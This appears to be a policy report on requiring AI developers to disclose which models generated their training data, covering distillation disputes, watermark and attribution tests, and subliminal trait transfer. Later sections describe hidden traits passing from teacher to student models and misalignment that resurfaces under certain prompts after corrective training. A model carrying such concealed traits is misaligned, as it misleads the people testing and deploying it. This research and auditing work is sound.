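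Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which makes a large effect plausible. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing a model trained with the disputed data to the same model trained without it, and only the Chinese developers could easily do this.

Beijing and the Chinese laboratories have dismissed the accusations. Just Security conceded in the spring that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. American developers have also used Chinese models, with Cursor building Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and NVIDIA generating much of its data with Chinese models. Those developers had permission, however, and the American companies' complaint is that the Chinese laboratories did not.

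### When naming a model admits a breach

Without disclosure, a provider has to infer from its own logs whether a customer is training a model. H.R. 8283 lists the kinds of clue that officials could use: the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and timing that matches another model's development. These clues can expose a campaign of 151 million exchanges, but they would rarely expose a firm that sent 30,000 customer-service questions over two months, because an ordinary business using the model to answer its customers would look much the same.

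In a provenance record, the customer states the model, the version, the number of examples and the purpose, so the provider does not have to guess them. The EU's public summary would give a provider at least the model's name. A large developer that has broken a distillation ban must therefore either give the provider evidence of the breach or file an incomplete summary and risk a fine.

A developer could also have bought the data. The EU form's gap for existing private datasets, combined with a distillation ban, gives developers a reason to buy from vendors without asking where the data came from. Anthropic found that resellers had already sold Chinese laboratories transcripts of conversations with American models, which the resellers had often saved without the users' knowledge. A buyer of such transcripts is unlikely to learn the system prompt and can't rely on what the seller says about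 the model.

In the United States, a company can't use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to leave part of a mandatory disclosure form blank, even if the answer would reveal a breach of contract. The right protects people rather than companies, and it concerns crimes, whereas breach of contract is a civil matter.

Even a private provenance record carries some risk, because a provider that sues the firm in an American court could demand its internal documents. The provider's lawyers would ask for the provenance record early. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm to record as little as possible, but the firm would then lack the information it needs to trace a fault.

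### The invented firm's 30,000 examples

The firm generated 30,000 of its 100,000 examples with P, a commercial model whose terms forbid training on its outputs. The firm opened the account in its own name and paid for every answer. It had about one five-thousandth as many exchanges with P as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

A lawsuit over them would be worth very little. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens per example and $10 per million tokens, the data cost

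30,000 × 1,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $300.

The provider would struggle to show that a helpdesk model had cost it much more. Its practical remedy is to close the account, which would hurt the firm if it also uses P for other work. The firm would also have to disclose the breach to a buyer or investor who asked about legal risks. If the firm were based outside the United States and H.R. 8283 passed as introduced, it could in theory be placed on a public list of attackers.

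The firm may already have drawn attention to itself by asking the provider which base model P was built on. It could now ask for permission too. A provider that allows exceptions might agree to a small project that doesn't threaten its business, perhaps for a fee. If the provider refused, the firm would have admitted the breach and gained nothing.

Writing only "a third-party model" would protect the firm for now, and California's law would probably accept it. But the firm's customers would lose the information they would need most if P turned out to have a flaw. For the same reason, the firm should keep the full entry for P in its internal record even if it publishes less.

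The cleanest solution is to replace the data. The firm still has the customers' questions, so it could get new answers from C, check them and retrain Helpdesk 2. LoRA training on 100,000 short examples is fairly cheap. C would then have influenced the whole dataset, because it would have written 50,000 examples and chosen which of Helpdesk 1's answers to keep for the other 50,000. Using a second open-weight model with a permissive licence would spread the risk better, provided it wasn't built on B.

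Retraining fixes the published record from then on but doesn't undo the breach. It also doesn't help a developer who spent millions of dollars on a large model before developers had to name their sources.

### A safe harbour or a confidential filing

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A legislature could create one for provenance disclosure by barring anyone from using a developer's mandatory statement about which models generated its training data as evidence of a breach of contract. The contract would still bind the developer, and the model's provider could still sue using its own logs as evidence.

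Providers would object that this rewards customers who broke their promises, although a provider would lose only evidence that the disclosure law itself had created. The more serious weakness is that a provider who learned from the public statement that the firm had trained on P could search the firm's account history and build a case from that, or close the account. To prevent this, the law would have to bar the provider from using anything it found because of the disclosure, and perhaps from closing the account. These restrictions would be hard to enforce and would interfere heavily with the provider's choice of customers.

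Confidential filing avoids the tip-off. The developer would give a regulator the names and versions of its generating models, and publish only a general description of any it had reason to keep private. The regulator could still find every affected model if P turned out to have a serious flaw. If both companies had filed their lineages, the regulator might also tell the firm whether P was built on B, which P's provider wouldn't say, without revealing anything else.

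But outside testers and customers, who are the most likely to notice a strange trait, would lose access to the names. Developers would also have to trust the regulator. The bill's confidentiality provisions protect information that owners of closed models provide, but do not similarly protect a developer who discloses using one. A Chinese company would have good reason to doubt that an American agency would keep its list from the agencies that wrote the September advisory.

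Neither confidentiality nor a safe harbour is enough alone. Even if a developer files confidentially with the regulator, a provider can demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit, so a safe harbour must cover the underlying record as well as the filing. If a safe harbour covers public statements but nothing is confidential, the provider can still close the developer's account. A law that combined the two could require public naming where the licence allows training, and accept a protected confidential filing where it doesn't.

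The protection should exclude developers who used false identities, stolen credentials or new accounts opened after a ban. This is close to the line Sokhansanj and Maldonado draw between fraud and an ordinary breach of terms. The protection should also mostly cover data generated before the disclosure duty began, because developers who generate data later know they will have to name the model and can choose one whose licence permits training.

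American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for violations they report promptly, provided the violations were neither deliberate nor criminal. A strict copy of that rule would help a firm whose engineer had overlooked P's terms, but not one whose managers had read them and trained on the outputs anyway.

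## Checking whether a declaration is true

Even with a safe harbour and confidential filing, some developers will omit a generating model or name the wrong one. The chance of catching them depends mostly on how much access the investigator has. An outsider who can only query the finished model can sometimes show that it was trained on a particular model's output. Finding out how much data that model generated, or which models' output it was trained on, usually requires the developer's files.

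### The green list

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a detector with the right key can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described the "green list" method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token, its software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. This makes the model more likely to pick a green word when several would fit, but when only one word fits, the model still picks it.

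Anyone who knows the rule for dividing the vocabulary can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If the green list holds a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *γT* green ones. For a text with *G* green tokens, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

which gives the number of standard deviations between the count and what chance would produce. In one example from the paper, the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and the text has 36 tokens. Chance would make about 9 of them green, but 28 are:

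*z* = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 7.3.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detect watermarked text by counting how many of its tokens come from a "green list" that the watermark makes the model favour. They flag a text when its *z*-score, which measures how far that count exceeds what chance would produce, is above 4. In theory, this threshold flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In a test with a green list of half the vocabulary, it detected 98.4 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, such as near-copies of text it had memorised.

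*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the real false-alarm rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one, because the formula only approximates how green tokens are distributed. Repetition also causes errors, since a repeated phrase scores the same way every time, so a detector should count each phrase only once.

A regulator with a developer's dataset and the key could run this test directly on the training examples. Outsiders rarely have the dataset, so they need a mark that carries over into the student model.

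### Traces of the mark in a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that it is possible to detect when a model has been trained on watermarked text. Such a model becomes slightly more likely to choose the words the watermark favours, and someone with the watermark's key can measure this. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the test worked even when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, with a p-value below 0.00001. This means that if the model had never seen watermarked text, the probability of a result at least that strong would be less than 1 in 100,000.

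To run the test, the auditor feeds marked text into the student, records the token it predicts at each position, and uses the key to count how many predictions are green. The student may copy a green token from the text it was given, so the auditor has to exclude repeated phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a less obvious error, in which a model that was not trained on the teacher's output scores above chance because its language resembles the teacher's. An auditor should therefore run the same test on unrelated models with a similar style before accusing anyone.

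Newer watermarks use the key to replace the random numbers that settle close choices between words, rather than favouring a fixed list, so the model's overall word frequencies stay the same. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether such marks also reach a student model. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write reasoning traces for mathematics problems under three watermarks: an older one, Google's SynthID-Text and their own. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 traces from each. All three marks were clearly detectable in the students, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for Meta's own scheme. Training on the marked traces still raised accuracy on a school mathematics test by 11 to 15 percentage points.

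The conditions favored the auditors, who had the key, the student's predictions and the exact training traces, every one of which was marked. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists factors that affect the signal's strength, including the marked share of the training text, the size of the student and the fine-tuning method. A developer can also have a second model rewrite the answers before training on them.

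### Who can use the key

Watermarks have recently become common enough to matter for disclosure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Anthropic introduced to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic has since added the watermark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that regulators, independent researchers and others can apply to use a detector in private preview.

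An inspector could use that detector to check a dataset for undeclared Claude text, but the check would have some large gaps. The mark is sparse in code and in factual passages, where few alternative words would fit, and developers generate a great deal of both. Text has no mark if Claude wrote it before the rollout or if it has been completely rewritten. A match doesn't identify the customer, and Anthropic says the key can show only whether Claude was probably involved, so an inspector couldn't use it to confirm a version number. The detector takes finished text, while the student test scores millions of separate predictions, so a regulator would probably need Anthropic's help to test a model.

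Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

Outsiders without the watermark key can do very little to check a declaration. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, using only prompts and replies. A published test failed to find the mark in ten configurations, although Anthropic says it is there. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Fable but not in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result was inconclusive. An unmarked Qwen model also showed a pattern of about the same size.

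None of these marks covers a student that learned only from another model's scores, because no text passes between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the scores instead in *Radioactive Feedback*. Their judge secretly raised or lowered an answer's score by 5 per cent of the scale, depending on harmless features such as whether a program worked from the top down or the bottom up. Students trained on those scores picked up the preferences. The test detected all 8 marked students and flagged none of 40 unrelated models. The method would suit a company that sells grading, but the company has to add the mark before anyone trains on its scores.

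### Testing for a shared base

Some tests need no watermark. The easier kind checks whether two models descend from the same base model, which is possible because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs only ordinary queries. The tester sends the same prompts to both models, measures how often their outputs match, and compares that rate with the rate for control models known to be unrelated. A match rate well above the controls suggests that the two models share a base.

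The invented firm could try this on P, the commercial model whose provider refused to name its base, because it has B's weights and an account with P. A high match rate would suggest that P, like Helpdesk 1, is closely related to the student. A low rate would be weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because heavy further training could have hidden the connection.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model descends from another. Models memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to text that came later in a base model's training, it very likely descends from that base. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller for all but six. The test requires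 the training data in its original order, so for most commercial models only the base model's developer could run it.

A lineage test can expose a false entry in the "base model" field, but it can't show that a model wrote training data, because a student model can learn from a teacher's outputs without sharing any of its weights.

### Naming the teacher from the student's answers

Comparing the wording of two models' answers is a poor way to identify a teacher model. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found a stronger signal in grammatical patterns, such as how often a verb follows a pronoun.

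Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. It builds a profile for each candidate teacher and measures how far the student's answers are from it. Some candidates are close to everyone, so the method corrects for that:

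score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of those distances.

Suppose a student is at distance 0.30 from teacher A, while the other candidates average 0.42 with a spread of 0.06. The score for A is −2. The student is slightly closer to teacher B, at 0.28, but the other candidates are also close to B, averaging 0.30 with a spread of 0.04, so the score for B is only −0.5. The method selects A because its score is lower.

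Jang and colleagues tried this on 12 public models that other groups had built from DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates every time, even though ten of the 12 models had gone through further training without any new R1 data. They also tested SCOUT on two groups of 19 small student models with known teachers. It identified the teacher for 18 of the 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT did not name any of the remaining candidates as the teacher.

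The method is poor at telling closely related models apart, so it may not distinguish one version of a teacher from the next. Enough later training can also erase the pattern, and the researchers say that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that a developer never used it. They haven't tested the method against developers who deliberately disguise a teacher's style, and some of the patterns look easy to disguise. Llama 3.3 tends to use headings such as "Step 1", and Qwen3-8B often writes "let me".

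With more access, an auditor can compare the student with an earlier version of itself. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected answers from each candidate teacher and measured how much more probable those answers were under the later version than under the earlier one. If a teacher's answers have an average loss per token (lower means more probable) of 1.5 under the earlier version and 1.2 under the later one, that teacher scores 0.3. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

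The method identified the right teacher for all 19 small student models, and in one experiment 32 training examples were enough. Deciding whether any candidate had been the teacher was harder, and the test for this confirmed only 13 of the 19. It raised no false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on the same teachers, but 5 in 19 when they calibrated it on others. It also failed completely on students of R1 when the auditors had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. Many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning, so the method would be least effective for the teachers that developers have most reason to conceal.

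A provider can check a declaration more reliably because it knows what questions it was asked. Chen and Du (2026) tested this in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, using 500 logged questions from the suspect. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group the suspect resembled. A single question provided almost no evidence, but all 500 together separated the two groups perfectly. The test still worked when the suspect's developer had paraphrased the teacher's text.

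With 50 innocent comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Certifying a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would take about 1,000 such models, which would be very expensive if the suspect model is large. None of the innocent models had learned from another teacher's reasoning, so the study doesn't show that the test could distinguish P's students from those of a similar rival.

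| Test | Access needed | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, on text | Key and text | 98.4% of 200-token passages caught | Code, rewriting |
| Watermark traces in a student | Key, marked text and the student's predictions | All three schemes detected | Little marked text in the mix |
| Marked scores | Registered pattern and queries | 8 of 8 caught, 0 of 40 falsely flagged | The judge's owner must plan ahead |
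| Training order | Base model's ordered data and the suspect's probabilities | Strong result for all but six of over 40 models | Finds a shared base, not a teacher |
| SCOUT | Queries only | 18 of 19 (mathematics) and 15 of 19 (conversation) caught, none falsely flagged | Closely related teachers |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint | 13 of 19 caught, 0 to 5 of 19 falsely flagged | Hidden reasoning, unfamiliar teachers |
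| Comparison models | Provider's query logs and the suspect | All caught, at about 2% false alarms | Cost, small study |

### When a model says it is ChatGPT

A model calling itself ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of distillation, though users sometimes post screenshots of this as proof. The web is full of chatbot conversations, and a model trained on scraped pages can learn that an assistant's usual reply to "Who are you?" is "ChatGPT". DeepSeek says its web data contained OpenAI answers, which would explain such a slip without deliberate distillation. A system prompt can also give a model any name.

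A model's giving its own name is also weak evidence about its training data, since a developer can teach it the right name with a few examples. A model's claim to be Claude may sometimes be literally true, because while Moonshot was relaying customers' requests to Claude, someone testing "Kimi" could have been talking to Claude. Relaying would make more careful tests misleading too, so an auditor should test the weights where possible, rather than the developer's online service.

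### Searching the training data for a trait

A regulator who has the dataset might want to check it directly for a hidden trait, whatever the declaration says about its source. Hadley and Gultepe tried this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They gave teacher models a favourite animal by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern (a steering vector) to a model's internal activity while it writes. The teachers then produced lists of numbers in the usual way.

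Before training any student model, the researchers fed the number lists to the original model and calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on them would push its internal activity. They then compared the average gradient with each animal's steering vector. In Gemma 2B, the gradients from a steered dataset aligned with the correct animal's vector, while the model's ordinary internal activity on the same lists did not reveal the trait. The numbers therefore contain a measurable trace of the trait that human readers and AI judges had failed to find.

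The trace was fainter in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared in both models when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. A company would normally use a system prompt to give a model a persona, so the method fails in the most common case. Hadley and Gultepe also knew which animals to compare, and they say they would probably not have identified the signal without having the right vectors in advance. For now, a regulator could use the method to follow up a specific suspicion about a steered teacher, but not to screen datasets.

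### Logs, invoices and witnesses

Records are less glamorous than statistical tests and usually more informative. A generation log lists each request to a model, with the prompt, version, time and answer. An inspector can pick rows of the training data at random and ask for the matching log entries. If 5 per cent of the rows have a false source, the chance that a sample of 100 misses all of them is

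0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1 per cent, provided that the inspector can recognise a false row. For an open-weight model, the inspector can load the recorded version, feed in the saved prompt and check whether the model would plausibly have written the saved answer. For a commercial model, the provider can confirm that it sent the answer.

Developers can forge their own logs, so outside documents such as invoices help in checking a declaration. Suppose a firm used a commercial model to generate 30,000 training examples of about 1,000 tokens each. The provider's invoices should show about 30 million tokens. If the firm had declared only 3,000 examples, it would have to explain the other 27 million tokens. It might have a good explanation, such as using the model to answer customers. Invoices don't cover open-weight models that a developer runs on its own machines, and a bill from a data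 vendor doesn't identify the model the vendor used.

Providers' query logs are the best outside record for commercial models. They show who requested answers but not what happened to those answers, and Chen and Du's test could partly fill that gap. However, providers delete old logs, and customers would reasonably object if a regulator could search the logs without a specific suspicion.

Whistleblowers can provide the missing evidence of intent. An engineer knows whether the 30,000 answers went into the training folder or only to customers, and may know that a manager asked for the source column to be deleted. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But regulators can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and in a small firm only two or three people may know, so the firm can easily guess who reported it.

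### Proving which data went into training

A dishonest developer could show the inspector a clean dataset, with perfect logs, and train on a different one. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed protocols for proving which data produced a given model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the data, its order and the random seed, and hands over hashes of everything so that nobody can swap the files later. An auditor then picks some stretches of training at random, repeats them and checks that each ends at the next saved checkpoint. Undeclared examples in one of those stretches would lead to different weights.

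Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so a rerun of the training rarely matches the original exactly. The auditor has to allow for small differences, which might hide a little undeclared data. An auditor who repeats only a sample of the training can also miss it. If the developer hid the data in one stretch out of 100 and the auditor repeats five at random, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent. The firm's LoRA run is small enough to repeat in full, but repeating 20 trillion tokens of pretraining to check a declaration is impractical.

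The auditor also has to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, would avoid this in principle, but producing one takes far more computing power than the training itself.

Even a perfect proof of which text a developer used wouldn't show who wrote it. A provider could help by signing each answer together with the model's version, much as C2PA manifests do for images. A developer could then prove that the provider's model wrote a particular row, but signatures wouldn't stop the developer from retyping an answer and declaring it human-written.

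### When most alarms are false

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 50 have an undeclared source. The test catches 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950. On average, it correctly flags 50 × 0.9 = 45 models and wrongly flags 950 × 0.05 = 47.5. More than half of the flags are false, although the test sounds accurate, because only one model in 20 has an undeclared source.

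In general, if a share *p* of models has undeclared sources, and the test has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table gives results for some other figures. The third row uses the rates from Rawat and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar teachers, and the last assumes the regulator tests only models it has had a credible tip about.

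| Situation | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models, 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 1,000 models, 90% caught, 2% false alarms | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 1,000 models, 13 in 19 caught, 5 in 19 false alarms | 34 | 250 | 12% |
| 100 models after tips, half of them guilty, 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 45 | 2 or 3 | 95% |

SCOUT's record of no false alarms looks better than any of these, but it is based on only 19 students at a time. A test that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of innocent models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none out of 19. At a 15 per cent error rate, screening 950 innocent models would produce more than 140 false alarms.

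Running a second test on flagged models helps if the two tests make different mistakes. Two tests of writing style may both wrongly flag a model that happens to sound like Claude, whereas an invoice is evidence that doesn't depend on style. A regulator would do better to start with tips, records and gaps in declarations, then test the models that look suspicious. A flag from mass screening might justify a request for logs, but it shouldn't be enough for a fine.

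### Four lies the firm could tell

The firm could omit P from its declaration. P wrote 30 per cent of the data, so SCOUT might detect its style, but the published accuracy figures come mostly from students with a single teacher. P's provider would be more likely to detect P's use, from its query logs, and an inspector with the firm's invoices would be very likely to. Omissions on this scale can be caught today. If P had written 300 of 100,000 examples, probably only the logs or a witness would reveal P's use.

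The firm could also name the wrong model, crediting C with P's 30,000 answers. An inspector with the dataset could run C on the saved prompts and find that C would rarely have produced those answers, and P's watermark might confirm that P did. An outsider might notice P's influence but be unable to show which rows were mislabelled. A false version number is much harder to catch, since successive versions produce similar text and a watermark may not distinguish them.

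A falsely declared share is very hard to detect from outside, because none of the tests above measures what fraction of the data a teacher wrote. A strong watermark signal could come from a large share, a bigger student or more passes through the data. The inspector's sample of 100 rows would quickly reveal a large misstatement, but only if the firm had handed over its real dataset.

The firm could also leave E out of its declaration. E wrote 8,000 training answers for Helpdesk 1 but none for Helpdesk 2, so it left at most a faint trace in Helpdesk 2, passed on through Helpdesk 1's answers. Later training may have erased that trace, and anything left would be hard to distinguish from Helpdesk 1's own style. A lineage test might still find E if it had been Helpdesk 1's base model, but to find it as a teacher, an inspector would need Helpdesk 1's training files from September 2025. When the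 undisclosed model was used to train a supplier's model, as with whatever taught P, the firm doesn't have the training files either and may be passing on a false declaration without knowing it.

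## Choosing who must disclose, what, and to whom

The hypothetical firm doesn't know which models generated P's training data, because P's provider won't disclose even which base model it used. A rule that applied only to the firm would leave that information out of the record. Legislators therefore have to decide which companies must disclose information and who should receive it.

### Four designs

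Under public naming, a developer publishes the names and versions of its generating models. The page for Helpdesk 2, the firm's new model, would list Helpdesk 1, P and C. Testers could use the list to decide what to look for, but P's provider and the firm's competitors could read it too.

Under confidential filing, the developer gives the same facts to a regulator. One model is Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal for quarterly reports on automated AI research. It draws on the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and would give developers four business days to report a material change. Trade secrets in the filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public would see mainly aggregate figures.

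Supply-chain disclosure goes only to firms that build on the data or the model. A vendor would attach the list to a dataset, and a developer would give it to companies that license the model. A confidentiality agreement can cover the list if only business partners receive it. Transparency Coalition's *Transparency and Synthetic Data* proposes that developers tell end users, as well as partners and clients, when they train on synthetic data. The group doesn't want limits on the practice.

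Record-keeping is the lightest duty. The developer writes the facts down and hands them over if a regulator asks, much as Chinese providers must explain their training data during an inspection.

The designs can work together. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), describes such a combination in SB 53, California's separate law on the risks of frontier AI, under which companies disclose evidence about their risk management and government bodies can check it. For generating models, the regulator could use the records to check the claims in a filing.

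| Design | Safety value | Cost | Exposure of trade secrets | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | High: anyone can choose tests or search after a flaw | Low for paperwork, higher for legal review | High | Moderate: outsiders can sometimes detect a missing name, but not a false share |
| Confidential filing | High for recalls, low for outside testing | Moderate: the regulator needs staff and secure systems | Low unless the filings leak | Moderate: the regulator can demand logs |
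| Supply-chain disclosure | High for buyers, none for anyone else | Low to moderate, since each supplier must answer its buyers | Moderate: a rival can become a customer | Fairly easy: buyers rarely see the logs |
| Records on request | Low until somebody asks | Low | Very low | Easy until an inspection |

Record-keeping by itself does the least for safety of the four designs, but the other three depend on it because a developer can't file or publish facts it never saved. All four therefore require mostly the same technical work. They differ in the later work of dealing with lawyers and regulators and answering customers' questions.

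### The case for a duty

Suppose a travel agency licenses Helpdesk 2 to answer travellers' questions. The agency receives the model but not its training data, so it can't see that half the examples came from a closely related model. Having the data might not help much either, since ordinary filters miss hidden traits.

Large customers can get provenance information by contract, because they can ask for the list and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses, and some suppliers already compete on provenance. A believer in free contracts could argue that the travel agency should do the same with the firm. But a small customer of a large provider has little bargaining power. The firm asked P's provider a narrower question and got nothing, and without a disclosure duty the provider may not have kept the answer.

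Disclosure also makes it possible to recall models that were trained on a flawed model's output. Nobody has yet documented an accidental hidden trait in a deployed model. That is a good reason to keep compliance costs low, but a weaker reason to delay the requirement, since companies can't recreate records of data they generated years earlier.

Lee makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on hidden traits. Outsiders can validate synthetic data only if they know how it was made, and access to the generating process helps them find faults in the data. Lee's example is a popular image generator that favoured pictures of white men because of biases in its own training data. Lee also notes that sharing the provenance of training data is one proposed way to prevent model collapse.

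Lee's article offers only limited support for a mandatory list, however. Lee mainly recommends incentives, such as public funding for open-source synthetic data, stronger disclosure rules for patents, and broad exceptions to trade-secret protection. Lee says these measures should add to ordinary regulation rather than replace it, so a mandatory list would be compatible with the proposals, but Lee doesn't design one.

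Lee helps answer the trade-secret objection, which xAI is pressing in its case against California. Lee argues that companies already have strong commercial reasons to generate synthetic data, so they have relatively little need for extra legal protection as an incentive. This is convincing for the names of generating models, but less so for a full recipe of prompts and proportions, which a rival could quickly copy.

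### Objections and replies

Developers have reason to disclose their source models even though hidden transfer through unrelated text mostly requires a shared base model. A buyer can't tell whether two models share a base unless somebody discloses it, and ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families. Disclosure also helps testers see which datasets need less testing, such as one whose sources all come from an unrelated family and wrote only mathematics.

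Publishing the name of the riskiest source, Helpdesk 1, would tell the travel agency something new, although the firm's managers already know about it. A duty to keep records would leave the managers better informed too, since they have already lost the prompt they gave E.

Another complaint is that the public can do little with a name. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that existing statements are vague and that even more detailed ones may not make companies accountable. People can know what went into a dataset without knowing why a company chose it or how to contest the choice. Orr also objects that companies write documentation after the fact, which makes a messy process look tidy.

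Orr is persuasive about California's one-line answers, and Shen and colleagues make a related point about facts that don't serve a law's purpose. But testers can use a generating model's name and version even without knowing why the model was chosen. A generation log also avoids the problem of tidy stories told afterward, because software writes it during the work. Orr's argument supports adding one field to the form for the task each model performed, since "P wrote refund answers" is much more informative than "P".

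### Testing behaviour instead

A regulator could test the finished model instead of requiring developers to disclose the sources of its training data. Behavioural tests can catch a bad trait wherever it came from, including human text, without revealing trade secrets. They also measure how the model behaves, which is what people care about. If testing were cheap and caught every bad trait, a disclosure duty would add little for safety.

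Testing is far from complete. Suppose an auditor checks Helpdesk 2 for 300 possible biases, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A harmless model would then fail about

300 × 0.05 = 15 tests.

The auditor can tighten the threshold, but would then need more questions to detect a real bias. If a declaration and its linked records narrow the list to 10 suspected traits, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.5.

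The list should include neighbouring traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers 30 different colour preferences and measured how training on each teacher's numbers changed the student's preference for every colour. Only 30 of the 900 resulting pairings compare the teacher's colour with the same colour in the student. Sometimes a related colour gained more than the teacher's favourite, and an auditor who tested only for the disclosed trait would have missed that gain. This may not hold for every kind of trait, but a tester who knows that a teacher favoured one airline should probably ask about its partner airlines too.

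A clean test result can also be misleading. Owain Evans, who worked on the owl experiment, has tested common remedies for misalignment, including adding good data and further corrective training. According to Qureshi's account of an interview with Evans, the treated models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often reappeared under certain prompts. A tester who knows what the training data looked like has a better chance of finding those prompts.

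Knowing the trait can also help with treatment. In inoculation prompting, a developer trains the student under a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt before using the model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that this reduced hidden transfer without much effect on what the student learned, and that more specific descriptions of the trait worked better. A developer who doesn't know the teacher's trait can't write a specific prompt. Evans's remedies included a similar technique, giving an innocent explanation for bad behaviour in the training data, so the developer should still test the result under varied prompts.

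Testing and disclosure therefore work best together. If a government could pay for only one, testing would be the better choice for dangerous abilities, because evaluators can name these in advance. Disclosure is more useful for odd traits that nobody thought to test for.

### How much data, and how far up the chain

A disclosure rule needs a minimum amount of generated data, or developers would have to name even models used only to correct typing errors. The minimum should apply separately to each generating model, because a threshold based on a new model's total synthetic data would exempt few large developers. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (2025) predicts that their reliance on such data will grow as human text runs short.

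No experiment has found a natural cut-off. *Distillation for Incrimination* replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of a biased teacher's data with answers from an unbiased model. Replacing more of the data reduced the bias passed to the student, but also the ability the student gained.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, and considers two explanations. Small datasets may contain too little information to identify the trait, or they may contain enough but the randomness of sampled text obscures it. If randomness is the obstacle, a disclosure threshold based on text experiments could be much too high for a student model that trains on its teacher's full probabilities.

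A workable rule might cover any model that supplied at least 1 per cent of the examples in one stage of training, or at least 10,000 examples in total. These figures are a judgement, but each threshold covers cases the other would miss. A percentage alone could omit huge datasets such as NVIDIA's 4.6-billion-token mathematics dataset, which is only about 0.02 per cent of the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data. E wrote only 8,000 examples, so a count alone would omit it, even though those examples made up 40 per cent of Helpdesk 1's fine-tuning data.

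The count should include answers that a model judged. Kapania et al. (2025) point out that an auxiliary model can also respond to another model in real time during training. In that case, there may be no finished dataset to measure, so the developer would count the responses and scores. Internal records should have no minimum, because a saboteur could deliberately stay below it.

The argument for tracing the whole chain is that traits can survive several generations. But the number of entries grows quickly. If every model has five generating models, three generations contain

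5 + 25 + 125 = 155 entries,

and the developer has first-hand knowledge of only the first five. Lawyers already draw a similar line in California. Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) includes a questionnaire that tells firms to answer for their own training content and modifications, without covering what the underlying model's provider did.

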